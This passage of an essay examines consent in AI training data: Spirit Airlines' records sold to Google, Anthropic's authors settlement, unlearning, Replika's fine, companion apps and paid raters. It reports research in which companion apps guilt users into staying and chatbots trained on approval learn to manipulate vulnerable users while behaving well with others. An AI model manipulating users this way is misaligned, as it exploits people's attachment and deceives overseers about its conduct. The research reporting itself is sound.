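The largest known sale followed the collapse of Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that shut down in May 2026. Google won an auction for its internal data with a $10 million bid. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) puts the total at about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, or about 1.7 cents each. The sale excluded passengers' profiles. An investment banker for Spirit told the court that the data contained no personally identifiable information. But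 *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) reports that the list of assets included payroll records, tax forms and employee data going back to 1986. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji are lawyers at EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief against the original terms.

*Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google* (AirlineGeeks) reports that the flight attendants' union objected to the sale and at first demanded that Spirit leave out all their data. The union later accepted a partial exclusion. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google agreed to exclude health records, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary and safety records, and identity documents. An independent assessor chosen jointly by Google and the union would check that the remaining data no longer identified people. Google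 also promised not to try to re-identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and a bankruptcy judge approved the sale eight days later.

The union acted somewhat like the data unions Posner and Weyl hope for, although it won privacy protections and no payment. Its agreement is still a poor substitute for each person's consent. A union can bargain for its members, but the emails also came from managers and outsiders, and most American workers have no union. But a bankrupt company owes its creditors whatever it can raise, and those creditors may include staff with unpaid wages. That is a stronger reason to sell aircraft, and perhaps maintenance manuals, than to sell a message about someone's divorce.

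### Who can agree to the sale of an office chat

Suppose a manager at an accounting firm writes to a colleague, "Priya is having surgery on Tuesday, so the audit of the bakery will be late. They can't make payroll anyway." The employer probably owns the copyright, and the message reveals something about Priya and the bakery's owner, who weren't part of the conversation. The employer can license its copyright, but it can't waive Priya's claim to medical privacy or the bakery's claim to confidentiality.

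Clients may have stronger legal protection than employees. Many contracts forbid a firm from sharing a client's information, and lawyers and doctors have professional duties of confidentiality that payment does not remove. A client also generally owns the copyright in the emails it sends. The records can also contain other companies' material. One of Spirit's software suppliers objected that some of the data might be its intellectual property, according to Law360's *Spirit Data Sale To Google Draws Objection From Springshot*.

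American employees have much less protection. Employers can generally read messages on their own systems, and staff handbooks often warn that they do. But an employee who accepts monitoring for security has not agreed to have those messages sold. Most US privacy laws exclude workers, as Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji point out, though California's covers them. Federal bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information that people provided as customers, but not as employees, which may be why Spirit's original agreement mentioned only consumers' privacy. Experts quoted in Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* thought the union's case raised new legal questions.

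In Europe, the GDPR protects both employees and customers, but asking employees to consent would rarely make a sale of workplace records lawful. Regulators doubt that employees can freely agree to a request from someone who controls their pay and promotion. An employer would usually have to rely on its legitimate interests instead, tell people about the sale, and show that the sale was compatible with its original purpose for collecting the data. That is hard to show for messages people wrote to arrange an audit, for example. Information about health or trade union membership has extra protection, and an employer's legitimate interests are not enough to justify selling it.

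Sellers can avoid the GDPR by making the data truly anonymous, and American brokers also promise to remove personal details. But removing Priya's name may not hide her identity if only one accountant was away that Tuesday. EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails* quotes Mayu Tobin-Miyaji telling WIRED that it's "not clear that anonymizing can fully get rid of privacy issues". Buyers also want the details that make anonymizing difficult, because teaching a model how an office works requires records of who asked whom for what.

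### Anthropic's payment to authors

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, paid authors for books it had already copied. It had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and three writers sued in 2024. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on books could be fair use, which requires no permission, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

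An author who accepts money from the Anthropic settlement gives up her claim over the past copying. Even if the payment satisfies her, she has not consented to the copying, because consent would have had to come first, when she could still refuse. Authors could leave the settlement and sue on their own, which gave them a choice about the remedy. The settlement gave Anthropic no licence for future training.

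Compensation paid after copying has an advantage over a small upfront payment, because by then both sides know more about what happened. But it can be too low to encourage companies to ask first. HarperCollins's licence cost the buyer $5,000 per title, while the settlement cost Anthropic about $3,000 per title. A company that expected to pay at most $3,000 per title for copying secretly would save money by never asking. The actual risk was much greater, because American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies, which would be $72 billion for 480,000 books.

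The ruling on fair use weakens authors' bargaining position more than the settlement strengthens it. Under the judge's reasoning, a company may buy a used book for a few dollars, scan it and train on it without the author's permission. Other courts need not follow that decision, and the Authors Guild regards unlicensed training as plainly illegal. But if the judge was right, HarperCollins asked for consent that the law does not require, and when an author refused, the AI company might have bought a used copy of her book and trained on it anyway.

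### What withdrawal can undo

Licence terms can stop many later uses of material, but they don't change a model that a company has already trained on it. After HarperCollins's three-year licence ends, the buyer should need a new agreement to train another model on the book. A contract can also require a buyer to delete its copies, stop reselling them and pass the deletion request on to its own customers. Reddit says that companies licensing its content must respect users' decisions to delete their posts.

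The certain way to remove a book's influence is to train the model again from the beginning without it, which for a leading model is far too expensive to do for one author. In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method. A developer divides the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If someone withdraws, only the model trained on her part needs retraining. The saving disappears when many people leave. If 100 people withdraw and their data lie in random parts, the expected share of parts that need retraining is

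1 − (19/20)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Splitting the data also tends to make the combined model worse, and a large language model benefits from learning from everything together.

Other methods try to make a finished model forget a passage. A developer can run the training on that passage in reverse until the model predicts it badly, while training on other text to preserve the model's general abilities. The model can then appear to have forgotten the passage when it hasn't. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested models treated this way and found that those meant to stay useful retained about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers stored the models' numbers less precisely, as is routinely done to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. These methods have continued to develop, but a seller can't yet rely on them as she could on deleting a file.

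A developer can also filter a model's answers so that users never see a passage from a book. This may be enough for an author who is worried about people reading her book for free, but it does little for someone who objects to having helped build the model.

Regulators sometimes order a company to delete the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, destroy facial recognition software it had trained on users' photos without proper permission. European data protection authorities said in 2024 that they might order a developer to erase a model trained unlawfully. Such orders are a strong threat to a small company with one model, but a regulator would hesitate to destroy a model with millions of users just because it contains one woman's emails.

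Keeping the data out of the next model is more realistic, since developers replace their models often. Even then, traces can remain, because companies may train new models partly on the answers of old ones. The company must also be able to find the data, which becomes harder the better de-identification protects the people who wrote it. If Google removes every sign of who wrote a Spirit message, a former flight attendant can't ask it to take hers out.

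### The comparison with biobanks

Companies that want broad permission can point to medicine, where people routinely give blood for research that nobody has yet planned. Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank collected samples and health information from about 500,000 volunteers, who agreed to health-related research in general, including research by companies. Scientists have since used the data for studies that nobody could have described in 2006. If this consent is valid, agreeing to "AI training" without a list of future models could be valid too.

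People can give broad consent if they know it is broad, but a biobank volunteer also has reasons to trust the people who manage her data. UK Biobank holds the data for a stated public purpose, checks that each proposed study fits that purpose, and has outside advisers on ethics. A volunteer can tell it to stop using her data and samples, though it can't undo finished research. To make this possible, it keeps a coded link between each volunteer and her data, and doesn't give that link to researchers.

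A dispute in Arizona shows what can happen when permission is broad and nobody checks later uses against what donors expected. From 1990, members of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe, gave blood to university researchers, understanding that it was for work on diabetes, which was common among them. The form they signed referred more generally to "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The form arguably covered some of this research. The migration work contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 and returned the blood.

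Oversight can disappoint people too. In 2023 the Observer reported that UK Biobank had given insurance companies access to data after public assurances that insurers would not get it. UK Biobank replied that the assurances concerned information about identifiable individuals and that it had approved only health research. A volunteer who trusted the assurances might still feel misled, but she could at least find out who used the data and why, and challenge the decision.

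Reddit asks users for permission at least as broad as a biobank's, but users have no comparable committee to refuse a buyer on their behalf. In the Spirit sale, an independent assessor reviews the de-identified data but not the products that Google later builds. Those products would be harder to review than medical studies. A biobank committee can compare a proposed study of heart disease with the purpose volunteers agreed to, whereas the same language model may help with both homework and military planning. A committee for training data would therefore have to specify in the licence which companies may train on the data, which uses of the resulting models they must forbid, and when they must ask for permission again.

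## Companion apps that use intimate conversations

People who use companion apps reveal private matters on purpose, because the app offers them someone to confide in, whereas employees mostly reveal such things in office chats by accident. Replika, made by the American company Luka, lets a user create a simulated friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor and talk to it by text or voice. The basic version is free, so users receive companionship rather than money in exchange for conversations that Luka can use to improve the language model behind the app.

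In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data. It later fined the company €5 million and announced the fine in May 2025 (Garante privacy, *AI*). The full decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025), describes how Luka turned conversations into training data.

### How a heart becomes a rating

Luka told the Garante in 2023 that it improved its model using users' reactions to messages, such as "love", "funny" or "meaningless", and their ratings of conversations as happy, neutral or sad, along with snippets of the surrounding conversation that showed what the user was reacting to. It removed names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers, then shuffled the snippets. Luka said that nobody could link the result to an individual, that it did not use conversations for advertising, and that it shared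 them only with essential service providers.

The reactions are preference data, although they may not feel like it to users. Suppose Carla, a widow, has talked to a companion called Leo every evening for eight months. When she taps "love" under one of Leo's messages, she probably means it as she would a heart sent to a friend, but for Luka the tap rates an answer. She hasn't agreed to rate anything unless somebody told her that her taps are ratings.

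Removing her name also protects her less than it seems to. Turin has about 850,000 residents. If half are women, 1.6% of those are 58, 6% of those are widows and 3% of those work in schools, the number who fit Carla's description is

850,000 × 0.5 × 0.016 × 0.06 × 0.03 ≈ 12.

One more fact, such as a daughter in Lisbon, would probably identify Carla. Shuffling helps because she mentions these facts on different evenings, so they end up in separate snippets. But Luka made the snippets from a database of everything users had sent, which keeps all of Carla's facts together. Shuffling protects her from people who see the training data, but not from a thief who gets into the database.

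Luka also said that it did not use personal data to develop its model. This is hard to reconcile with its own description, because removing names from someone's messages is itself a use of those messages, and the GDPR requires a legal ground for it.

### What the Garante decided

The Garante judged Replika mainly as it stood on 2 February 2023, and then checked what Luka had fixed.

| | 2 February 2023 | April 2025 |
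|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Not linked to particular uses, and none given for improving the model | Stated for each use |
| Privacy notice | In English only, with no storage period and no clear statement that the app was for adults | Clear that the app is for adults, but still in English only and with no storage period |
| Age checks | None. Sign-up required a name, email address and gender | Users had to give a date of birth, but could get round the check |

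*The Garante's main findings on Replika.*

In its old privacy policy, Luka wrote that it processed data when this was necessary for the service, when users had consented or when the law otherwise allowed it. Users could not tell which of these grounds applied to which use of their data. Luka told the Garante that it relied on its contract with users to process conversations and on its legitimate interests to develop the model. It cited legitimate interests in an undated risk assessment, but did not argue that it needed the data or that users' interests did not outweigh its own.

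This finding matters more for consent than the size of the fine does. Luka did not claim that users had agreed to the training, and the policy available to them in February 2023 did not distinguish training from running the chat. So a defender of free companion apps cannot say that Carla traded her conversations for company, because nobody had offered her that trade.

A company can lawfully use specially protected data, such as details of someone's health or sex life, if the person gives explicit consent. Luka made the bolder claim that users give this consent when they spontaneously mention such details. The Garante did not rule on the argument, but it is weak. If Carla tells Leo that she has stopped taking her antidepressants, she has clearly agreed that the app may process this sentence to reply, but she has said nothing about whether Luka may use it to train a model.

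The decision left open whether Luka could lawfully train on the conversations. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into that question and asked Luka what data it had used, how it had assessed the risks and whether it had made the data anonymous. The announcements up to July 2026 in Garante privacy's *Press Room* include no ruling from this inquiry, but that list is selective and also omits the Replika fine.

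Luka has appealed against the fine. It had earlier claimed to have staff in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch regulator in charge, but the Garante found no evidence of a Dutch office. A court has already overturned another of the Garante's AI fines. In March 2026 the Court of Rome upheld OpenAI's appeal against a decision about ChatGPT, according to a notice attached to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the court decided the case almost entirely on a procedural point. A court could likewise decide Luka's appeal without considering what Luka's users understood.

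### What Replika's rivals do with conversations

Character.AI, Replika's best-known rival, lets people create characters and chat with them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in the company, praised the potential of a "magical data feedback loop", in which users' activity improves the model, which then attracts more use. In 2024 Character.AI licensed its language model technology to Google. Such a deal shows that a company can keep a promise not to share conversations and still pass on a model that learned from them.

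The Garante fined Character.AI's developer €158,000 in July 2026. Help Consumatori's *Intelligenza artificiale, il Garante privacy sanziona Character.AI* (2026) reports that the authority faulted the privacy notice and the protection of minors, and found that the company had assessed the risks to users' data too late. The GDPR articles listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026) include several duties to inform people but not Article 6, which requires a legal basis, so this decision doesn't settle whether training on companion chats is lawful either.

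Meta, which also offers AI characters, has gone further on advertising than Luka said it had. Since December 2025, in most countries outside Europe, it has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the adverts and posts they see. It says it does not target adverts using conversations about topics such as health, religion or sexual orientation, but much of what people tell a companion falls outside those categories. For example, a user who says she hasn't been able to sleep since her husband died has not mentioned a diagnosis or a faith, but that information would be useful to companies selling mattresses or funeral plans.

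### Why this differs from selling a shopping record

Eight months of supermarket purchase records also reveal a lot about Carla, and she may find it equally hard to foresee how the supermarket will use them. But she would buy the same bread whether or not anyone kept the receipts, whereas the record of her conversations with Leo contains things she says because Leo is there to listen.

Carla's first messages were about the weather and her job. By the third month she was describing her husband's last weeks in hospital, and by the sixth she had told Leo about her daughter's divorce. No single evening felt like a large disclosure, because each went only a little further than the last. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated chat histories containing 413,509 messages, or about 1,700 per donor. People with smaller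 social networks were more likely to use the app for companionship. People who used it this way reported lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively and disclosed a lot. The study can't show whether the companionship use or the lower well-being came first, since unhappy people may have more to confide. Either way, the fullest records may come from people who have few others to talk to.

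The app also rewards disclosure, because Leo's replies suit Carla better the more she tells him. A shop, by contrast, can sell her a winter coat without knowing that she is lonely. When she confides in Leo, she is using the product as its developer intended, not being careless, so advice to "share less" amounts to advice not to use it.

Leaving Replika gets harder for her each month because she would lose Leo, whereas changing supermarket would only lose her some loyalty points. In February 2023, Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic conversation from the app. Some weeks later it restored the feature, but only for people who had been users before that month. De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode and found that many users felt their companion had become someone else, and that some mourned. In further studies, users of companion apps felt closer to their companion than to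 their best human friend.

Some companion apps make it harder to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 conversations on six apps in which the user said goodbye. In more than a third, the app replied with a message that might keep the user there, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The researchers then tested such messages on 3,300 American adults. The most effective messages increased what people wrote after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly by making them curious or angry. Enjoyment did not explain the increase. A company that trains AI on these chats collects more data when users find it hard to stop.

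Carla accepted the terms on the first evening, before she was attached to Leo. If another app would have suited her equally well then, she would have chosen it over any term that bothered her as much as losing €5. Eight months later, losing Leo would hurt as much as losing €300, so she would put up with any term that bothered her less than that. If Luka now told her about the training and she stayed, this would show only that she minds it less than losing €300. She might still mind it as much as losing €250, fifty times the amount that would once have made her leave.

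### How strong the dependence is

In the best experiment on dependence, Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This is evidence against the view that confiding in a chatbot creates dependence.

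Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the experiment, whatever they talked about. But they chose how much to use it, so the experiment can't show that heavy use caused the harm. ChatGPT is also not designed as a partner, and the experiment lasted four weeks, much less than Carla's eight months. Most users of companion apps are probably no more dependent than people who watch a lot of television. Consent is a problem for a minority of heavy users, who also supply a large share of the conversations.

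### Children who are not supposed to be there

The Garante found that until February 2023 Replika did not block users even when they made clear that they were minors, and could give them sexually explicit replies. Luka then added an age check and a 24-hour wait before a rejected user could try again. In 2025 the authority's technicians bypassed the wait by browsing in private mode and using a different email address. They also found that a child who had lied about her age at sign-up could later enter her real date of birth in her profile and keep her account.

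The Garante nevertheless dropped its charge that Luka had broken the rules on children's consent. It reasoned that Replika was not offered to minors, so Luka did not need a legal basis for processing that it presumably did not carry out. Oddly, this means that a company that admits thirteen-year-olds must ask their parents for consent, while one that bans them but fails to keep them out need not. Luka still gained nothing overall by ignoring children, because the Garante penalised it for the missing age checks.

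In Italy, a fourteen-year-old can legally consent to an online service's use of her data, but she may not be competent to consent to this use. She may understand that a company keeps her messages and still be unable to imagine how she will feel at thirty about what she wrote at fourteen. Common Sense Media, an American charity, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Roughly a quarter of those who had tried one had shared personal information with it. The survey's broad definition of companions included some use of general chatbots.

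Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025, after parents sued it over their children's suicides and self-harm. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, has since told the company to make its age checks work, stop blocked children from registering again and make minors' profiles private by default, according to Help Consumatori. The company had 120 days to report back. Reliable checks also have a drawback for adults, because someone who wants to talk anonymously about her marriage may first have to show a passport.

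On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots, test them for harm to children, enforce age limits, and use or share what people reveal in conversation. Luka did not receive an order. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies must answer, but the FTC decides what to publish and when. A similar study of social media and video services began in December 2020 and led to a staff report in September 2024.

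Under the FTC's revised children's privacy rule of 2025, a parent who lets a child under 13 use a service has not also agreed to let the company share the child's data with third parties. The FTC explained that sharing data with third parties to train AI is not integral to a service and needs the parent's separate permission. This requirement does not cover a company that trains its own model, as Luka does, or users aged 13 and older.

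### The case for leaving adults alone

Carla might find this concern insulting. She is a competent adult, Leo has helped her through the worst year of her life, and she would rather let a company have her messages than go back to silent evenings. Some research supports her. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These were users' own accounts, with no comparison group, but a benefit like that would outweigh a good deal of lost privacy.

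Her defenders can add that attachment always comes after agreement. A patient consents to therapy before she trusts the therapist, and a year later she would find it painful to leave, but nobody thinks her consent has lapsed. Luka also told the Garante that it used reports of offensive replies to improve the model and had built filters for conversations about self-harm. Carla benefits from this work, so perhaps she should contribute to it.

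The comparison with therapy is fair, but it helps Luka less than it first appears. Therapy remains acceptable after a patient becomes attached because the therapist must keep their conversations confidential and may not use the patient's attachment for other ends. A therapist who wanted to publish a patient's story would need separate permission, and could not threaten to end the treatment if the patient refused. These duties make the patient's early consent safe, and a companion app's terms of service create few of them.

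The value of the service also does not show that users accept the training. Carla's evenings with Leo would be just as good if Luka left her messages out of the next model. Her contribution may not make the app better for people like her, either. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, and found that the models learned to manipulate users who were easy to manipulate, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved well with the rest. Real training includes safeguards that the simulation lacked. Still, a companion trained on "love" reactions learns to say what users love, which may differ from what is good for them.

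The defence is strongest for training on safety reports, because a user who flags a reply as offensive wants the developer to read it and act on it. She has largely authorised the use by flagging the reply, whereas a user who taps a heart hasn't indicated that she wants the developer to read the reply or do anything about it.

### Three remedies for Carla

Luka could ask Carla again after three months. By then she would know what kind of things she tells Leo, which she could only guess at on the first evening. The request could list her husband's illness, her medication and her daughter's divorce. Luka would have to keep her messages out of training until she answered. Luka should also show the request outside the conversation, because Carla might agree to please Leo if the words seemed to come from him.

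But asking again would achieve little if refusing meant losing Leo. She would be deciding whether to give up an attachment worth €300 to her, so Luka would learn less about her view of training than it did from her answer on the first evening. She would also come to dismiss frequent requests as she does other banners.

Separating the two decisions solves this problem. Carla could accept the terms for talking to Leo and control training with a separate switch that is off by default and affects nothing else. She would lose nothing by refusing, so if she turned the switch on, Luka would have good evidence that she agreed. Luka instead relies on legitimate interests. European law lets Carla object to the training, but she has to know about it and take the first step. The experiments on gift cards and hidden privacy settings suggest that few people would.

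Luka would get less data, and from an unusual group of users, but it might still get enough. If one user in twenty agreed, an app with a million users would have 50,000 volunteers. Luka could also ask about single exchanges, with a button marked "Send this to our developers" next to the heart. The button would interrupt the conversation only when Carla chose to press it.

A paid version without training is the weakest of the three. It would suit a user with money who dislikes being studied, and it would help to fund the service. But Carla earns a school worker's wage, and at €8 a month she would pay €96 a year to keep private what she has already said. As with Meta's "consent or pay" offer, a low number of subscriptions would not prove that the other users were content. Luka could also raise the price as people became more attached. The paid version that it described to the Garante in 2023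 offered romantic conversation, so paying customers would have had more to hide and would also have given Luka their card details.

The best arrangement for Carla would be a switch that is off by default and a reminder after three months, when she knows what she would be giving away. That wouldn't protect her daughter, whose divorce Carla has described to Leo in detail. Luka's old privacy policy had a section on "People mentioned in the chat", so the company knew that its users talked about others. Carla can't consent for them, and her daughter doesn't know that Leo exists. Luka could protect the daughter only by leaving such passages out of training even when Carla has consented.

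## Paid raters who compare AI answers

Paid raters know they are rating answers because that is their job, whereas a user who taps a heart may not know that it counts as a rating. But a rater who is happy with the job may still object to how closely the company watches her, or to what it builds from her judgments. Millions of people who never rated anything will also use the finished model.

### How comparisons train a model

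Suppose Inês, a translator in Lisbon, compares answers on an AI training platform. A user has asked whether to lend €2,000 to a brother who never repaid the last loan. Answer A praises the user's generosity and suggests going ahead, while answer B explains the risks. Inês clicks the one she prefers and moves on to the next pair.

In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use thousands of such clicks to fit a reward model, a second AI model that gives each answer a score r. The scores have to predict raters' choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

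P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), so a rater should choose A about 73% of the time. Each time a rater chooses B instead, the software moves the two scores a little closer together. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. The developer then has the language model write new answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually while limiting how much it can change from its starting point.

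The 73% could mean that all the raters slightly prefer A, or that 73 in 100 firmly want encouragement and the other 27 firmly want to hear the risks. The formula treats these cases alike. A model trained to score well will tend to encourage everyone, including people who would rather hear the risks.

Developers have since moved beyond this method. Direct preference optimisation, from 2023, does without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula, but the score of an answer is

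β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability),

where the probabilities are how likely the language model is to write that answer now and how likely it was before this training. The constant β controls how far the model may move. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the formula gives A an 80% chance of winning. For mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer directly, so developers need fewer opinions. For many other tasks, an AI model grades the answers against written criteria, and developers pay specialists to write the criteria. Human comparisons are now one source of feedback among several.

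### Ratings for £12 an hour

In 2023, researchers led from Oxford recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. A university ethics committee reviewed the project. Participants wrote how they thought an AI should behave, then rated answers from 21 language models. Their responses became a public dataset named PRISM. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment about two years later with 530 of the same people. They talked with four models about four subjects, without knowing which model was which, and ranked and rated the conversations.

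Participants earned £12 an hour and took 52 minutes on average, so a typical payment was about £10.40. Each person made about 128 judgments, which works out to roughly 8 pence per judgment. The researchers asked for informed consent to the study and to linking the new answers with the old ones. Asking about the link made sense because combining two sets of answers from the same person reveals more about them.

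This consent was good by the standards of most data deals. Participants knew that they were rating AI models for researchers and how much they would earn, and anyone who declined gave up about £10. They also knew they were in a study, a warning Carla did not have when she confided in Leo, so they could decide what to reveal. In the one conversation of the four that was about emotional wellbeing, for example, a participant could talk about a stressful commute and leave out her marriage.

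They also agreed to very wide reuse. The terms of the original dataset let others use it for research, teaching and building AI systems, and forbid attempts to identify the participants. This resembles the broad consent that UK Biobank asks for, except that anyone can download this dataset and no committee checks each use. Participants who change their minds can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

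The ban on identifying people matters too, because the researchers collected participants' age, religion, marital status and country of birth along with their conversations. Kirk and colleagues' table of birthplaces lists one participant each born in Cuba, Jamaica and Malawi, and such details might make these three as easy to identify as Carla.

The researchers also had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o play the part of each participant, using her profile from the first study. These imitations ranked the four models in roughly the same order as real people, but they poorly predicted individual choices. They rarely brought up divisive subjects such as abortion, and in one version they were about six times as likely to favour the answer listed first as the one listed last. Better imitations could let a developer pay someone for an hour and then generate any number of further ratings in her name.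 A participant who agreed to give her opinion hasn't obviously agreed to that, so a fair consent form would mention it.

### The complaints about Outlier

Most commercial rating happens without university oversight. Scale AI, an American company 49% owned by Meta, runs Outlier, a platform where people write prompts, rank answers and correct a model's mistakes. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) reports that Outlier has more than 900,000 workers and that Scale's customers include Meta, OpenAI and Google.

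noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale on 27 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that each concerns one worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands, because Scale has no main office in the EU that would put a single regulator in charge.

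The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Some allegedly record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of a whole work session. Other trackers are ordinary advertising tools that send data to companies such as LinkedIn, TikTok and Facebook. noyb's lawyer asked why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks someone is working on.

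Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a company that checks identities. According to the complaints, these checks are invasive and Scale repeats them without explanation. Four workers also allegedly asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and got no answer.

Scale told Reuters the next day that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate" and that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Scale said it uses these tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

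Scale's clients pay for human judgment, so it has good reason to guard against fraud. A rater could paste each pair of answers into a chatbot and submit its choice, or rent her account to someone else. Identity checks and some monitoring make such fraud harder, but it is much less clear why an advertising tracker would.

Outlier's own documents support part of Scale's defence. Popular AI (2026) reports in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* that the privacy policy mentions selfies, facial measurements and activity records, as well as the sharing of personal information with advertising networks. A separate notice covers a tool that takes a screenshot about once a minute on some projects. The screenshots may include other tabs and notifications, so one could capture a private message from Inês's sister. Scale says that it normally deletes the screenshots after seven days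 and that workers activate the tool themselves.

But in the same notice, Scale says that its legal basis for this monitoring under the GDPR is its legitimate interests, not consent. The two statements are compatible, since a company can ask workers to agree and still rely on a different legal basis. But if Scale's legal case doesn't need the workers' agreement, Scale can't use that agreement as its main answer to people who find the monitoring unfair.

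### What raters earn

Scale pays Outlier's workers by the task, which makes hourly earnings hard to compare. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers from several countries describe hours of mostly unpaid training and meetings. Counting that time, a language specialist in Portugal estimated that she earned around $4 an hour, and a worker in the United States estimated less than $5. The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, but it doesn't apply to independent contractors, and Scale classifies its workers as contractors.

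These are individual estimates, and other workers may earn more, especially specialists in fields such as physics. PRISM-X paid £12 an hour, about three times as much, but slightly below the £12.21 minimum wage for adult employees in Britain for most of 2025. People on Prolific also spend unpaid time looking for studies.

Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for DiPLab, told Reuters that workers described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A worker who slept for eight hours and worked the other sixteen would have less than five minutes per task. The bonus adds 50 cents to a dollar per task, but only if she completes all 200, so at task 150 she has a strong reason to stop reading carefully. If she does, the developer would be training its model on preferences she gave in a hurry.

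Eric Posner and Glen Weyl hope that people who supply data will one day count as workers. Raters already work for their pay, but many still have little bargaining power. Pulitzer Center reports that thousands of advertisements for AI trainers at Mindrift came with no promise of work. Whether such pay is also exploitative depends on how the parties divide the gains, as with other data sales.

### What a rater agrees to

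When Inês joins a platform like Outlier, she clicks through one set of terms that covers three decisions, and she might well choose differently on each if asked separately.

| | PRISM-X | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| The work | About 52 minutes at £12 an hour | Payment by the task, with some unpaid training |
| The monitoring | Researchers recorded conversations, ratings and which models people gave their attention to | Screen pictures on some projects, identity checks and, according to the complaints, up to 19 trackers |
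| The use of the judgments | Research, with data released for others to use | Products of Scale's clients |

*What participants and workers agreed to, or allegedly had to accept.*

A rater's consent to the work is the easiest to establish. After ten minutes she knows what comparing two answers involves, and she can stop. The main things she may not know at the start are how much unpaid time the job takes and whether there will be tasks next week.

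Monitoring is a separate matter because raters can't see much of it. Inês can see a request to share her screen and understand why a client would want it, but she can't see a tracker send the address of her task page to an advertising company. A sentence in the privacy policy may give her a fair chance to find out, but Svirsky's experiment suggests that few people would look. According to the screen notice, automated checks can also lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases because of a single picture. She is therefore agreeing to let software decide whether she has cheated, which is a bigger concession than being watched.

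A rater may know least about how the client will use her judgments. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that companies often don't tell data workers whom or what they are labelling for. Clients understandably want to keep unreleased products secret, but the purpose of the work matters to a rater's consent, as it did to the HarperCollins authors who were not told who the buyer was. Scale's customers include the US government, and according to Rijo the ceiling on one of its military agreements rose from $100 million to $500 million in May 2026. A pacifist might gladly improve a homework helper but be appalled to improve a tool for an army. Scale could respect that difference without naming the client by telling raters the general kind of use and letting them decline it.

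Some raters also suspect that they are making their own work obsolete. In a survey of American data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Raters who believe this and keep working can still be giving valid consent, but the number of tasks they accept doesn't show that they approve of the product.

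### When refusing costs a job

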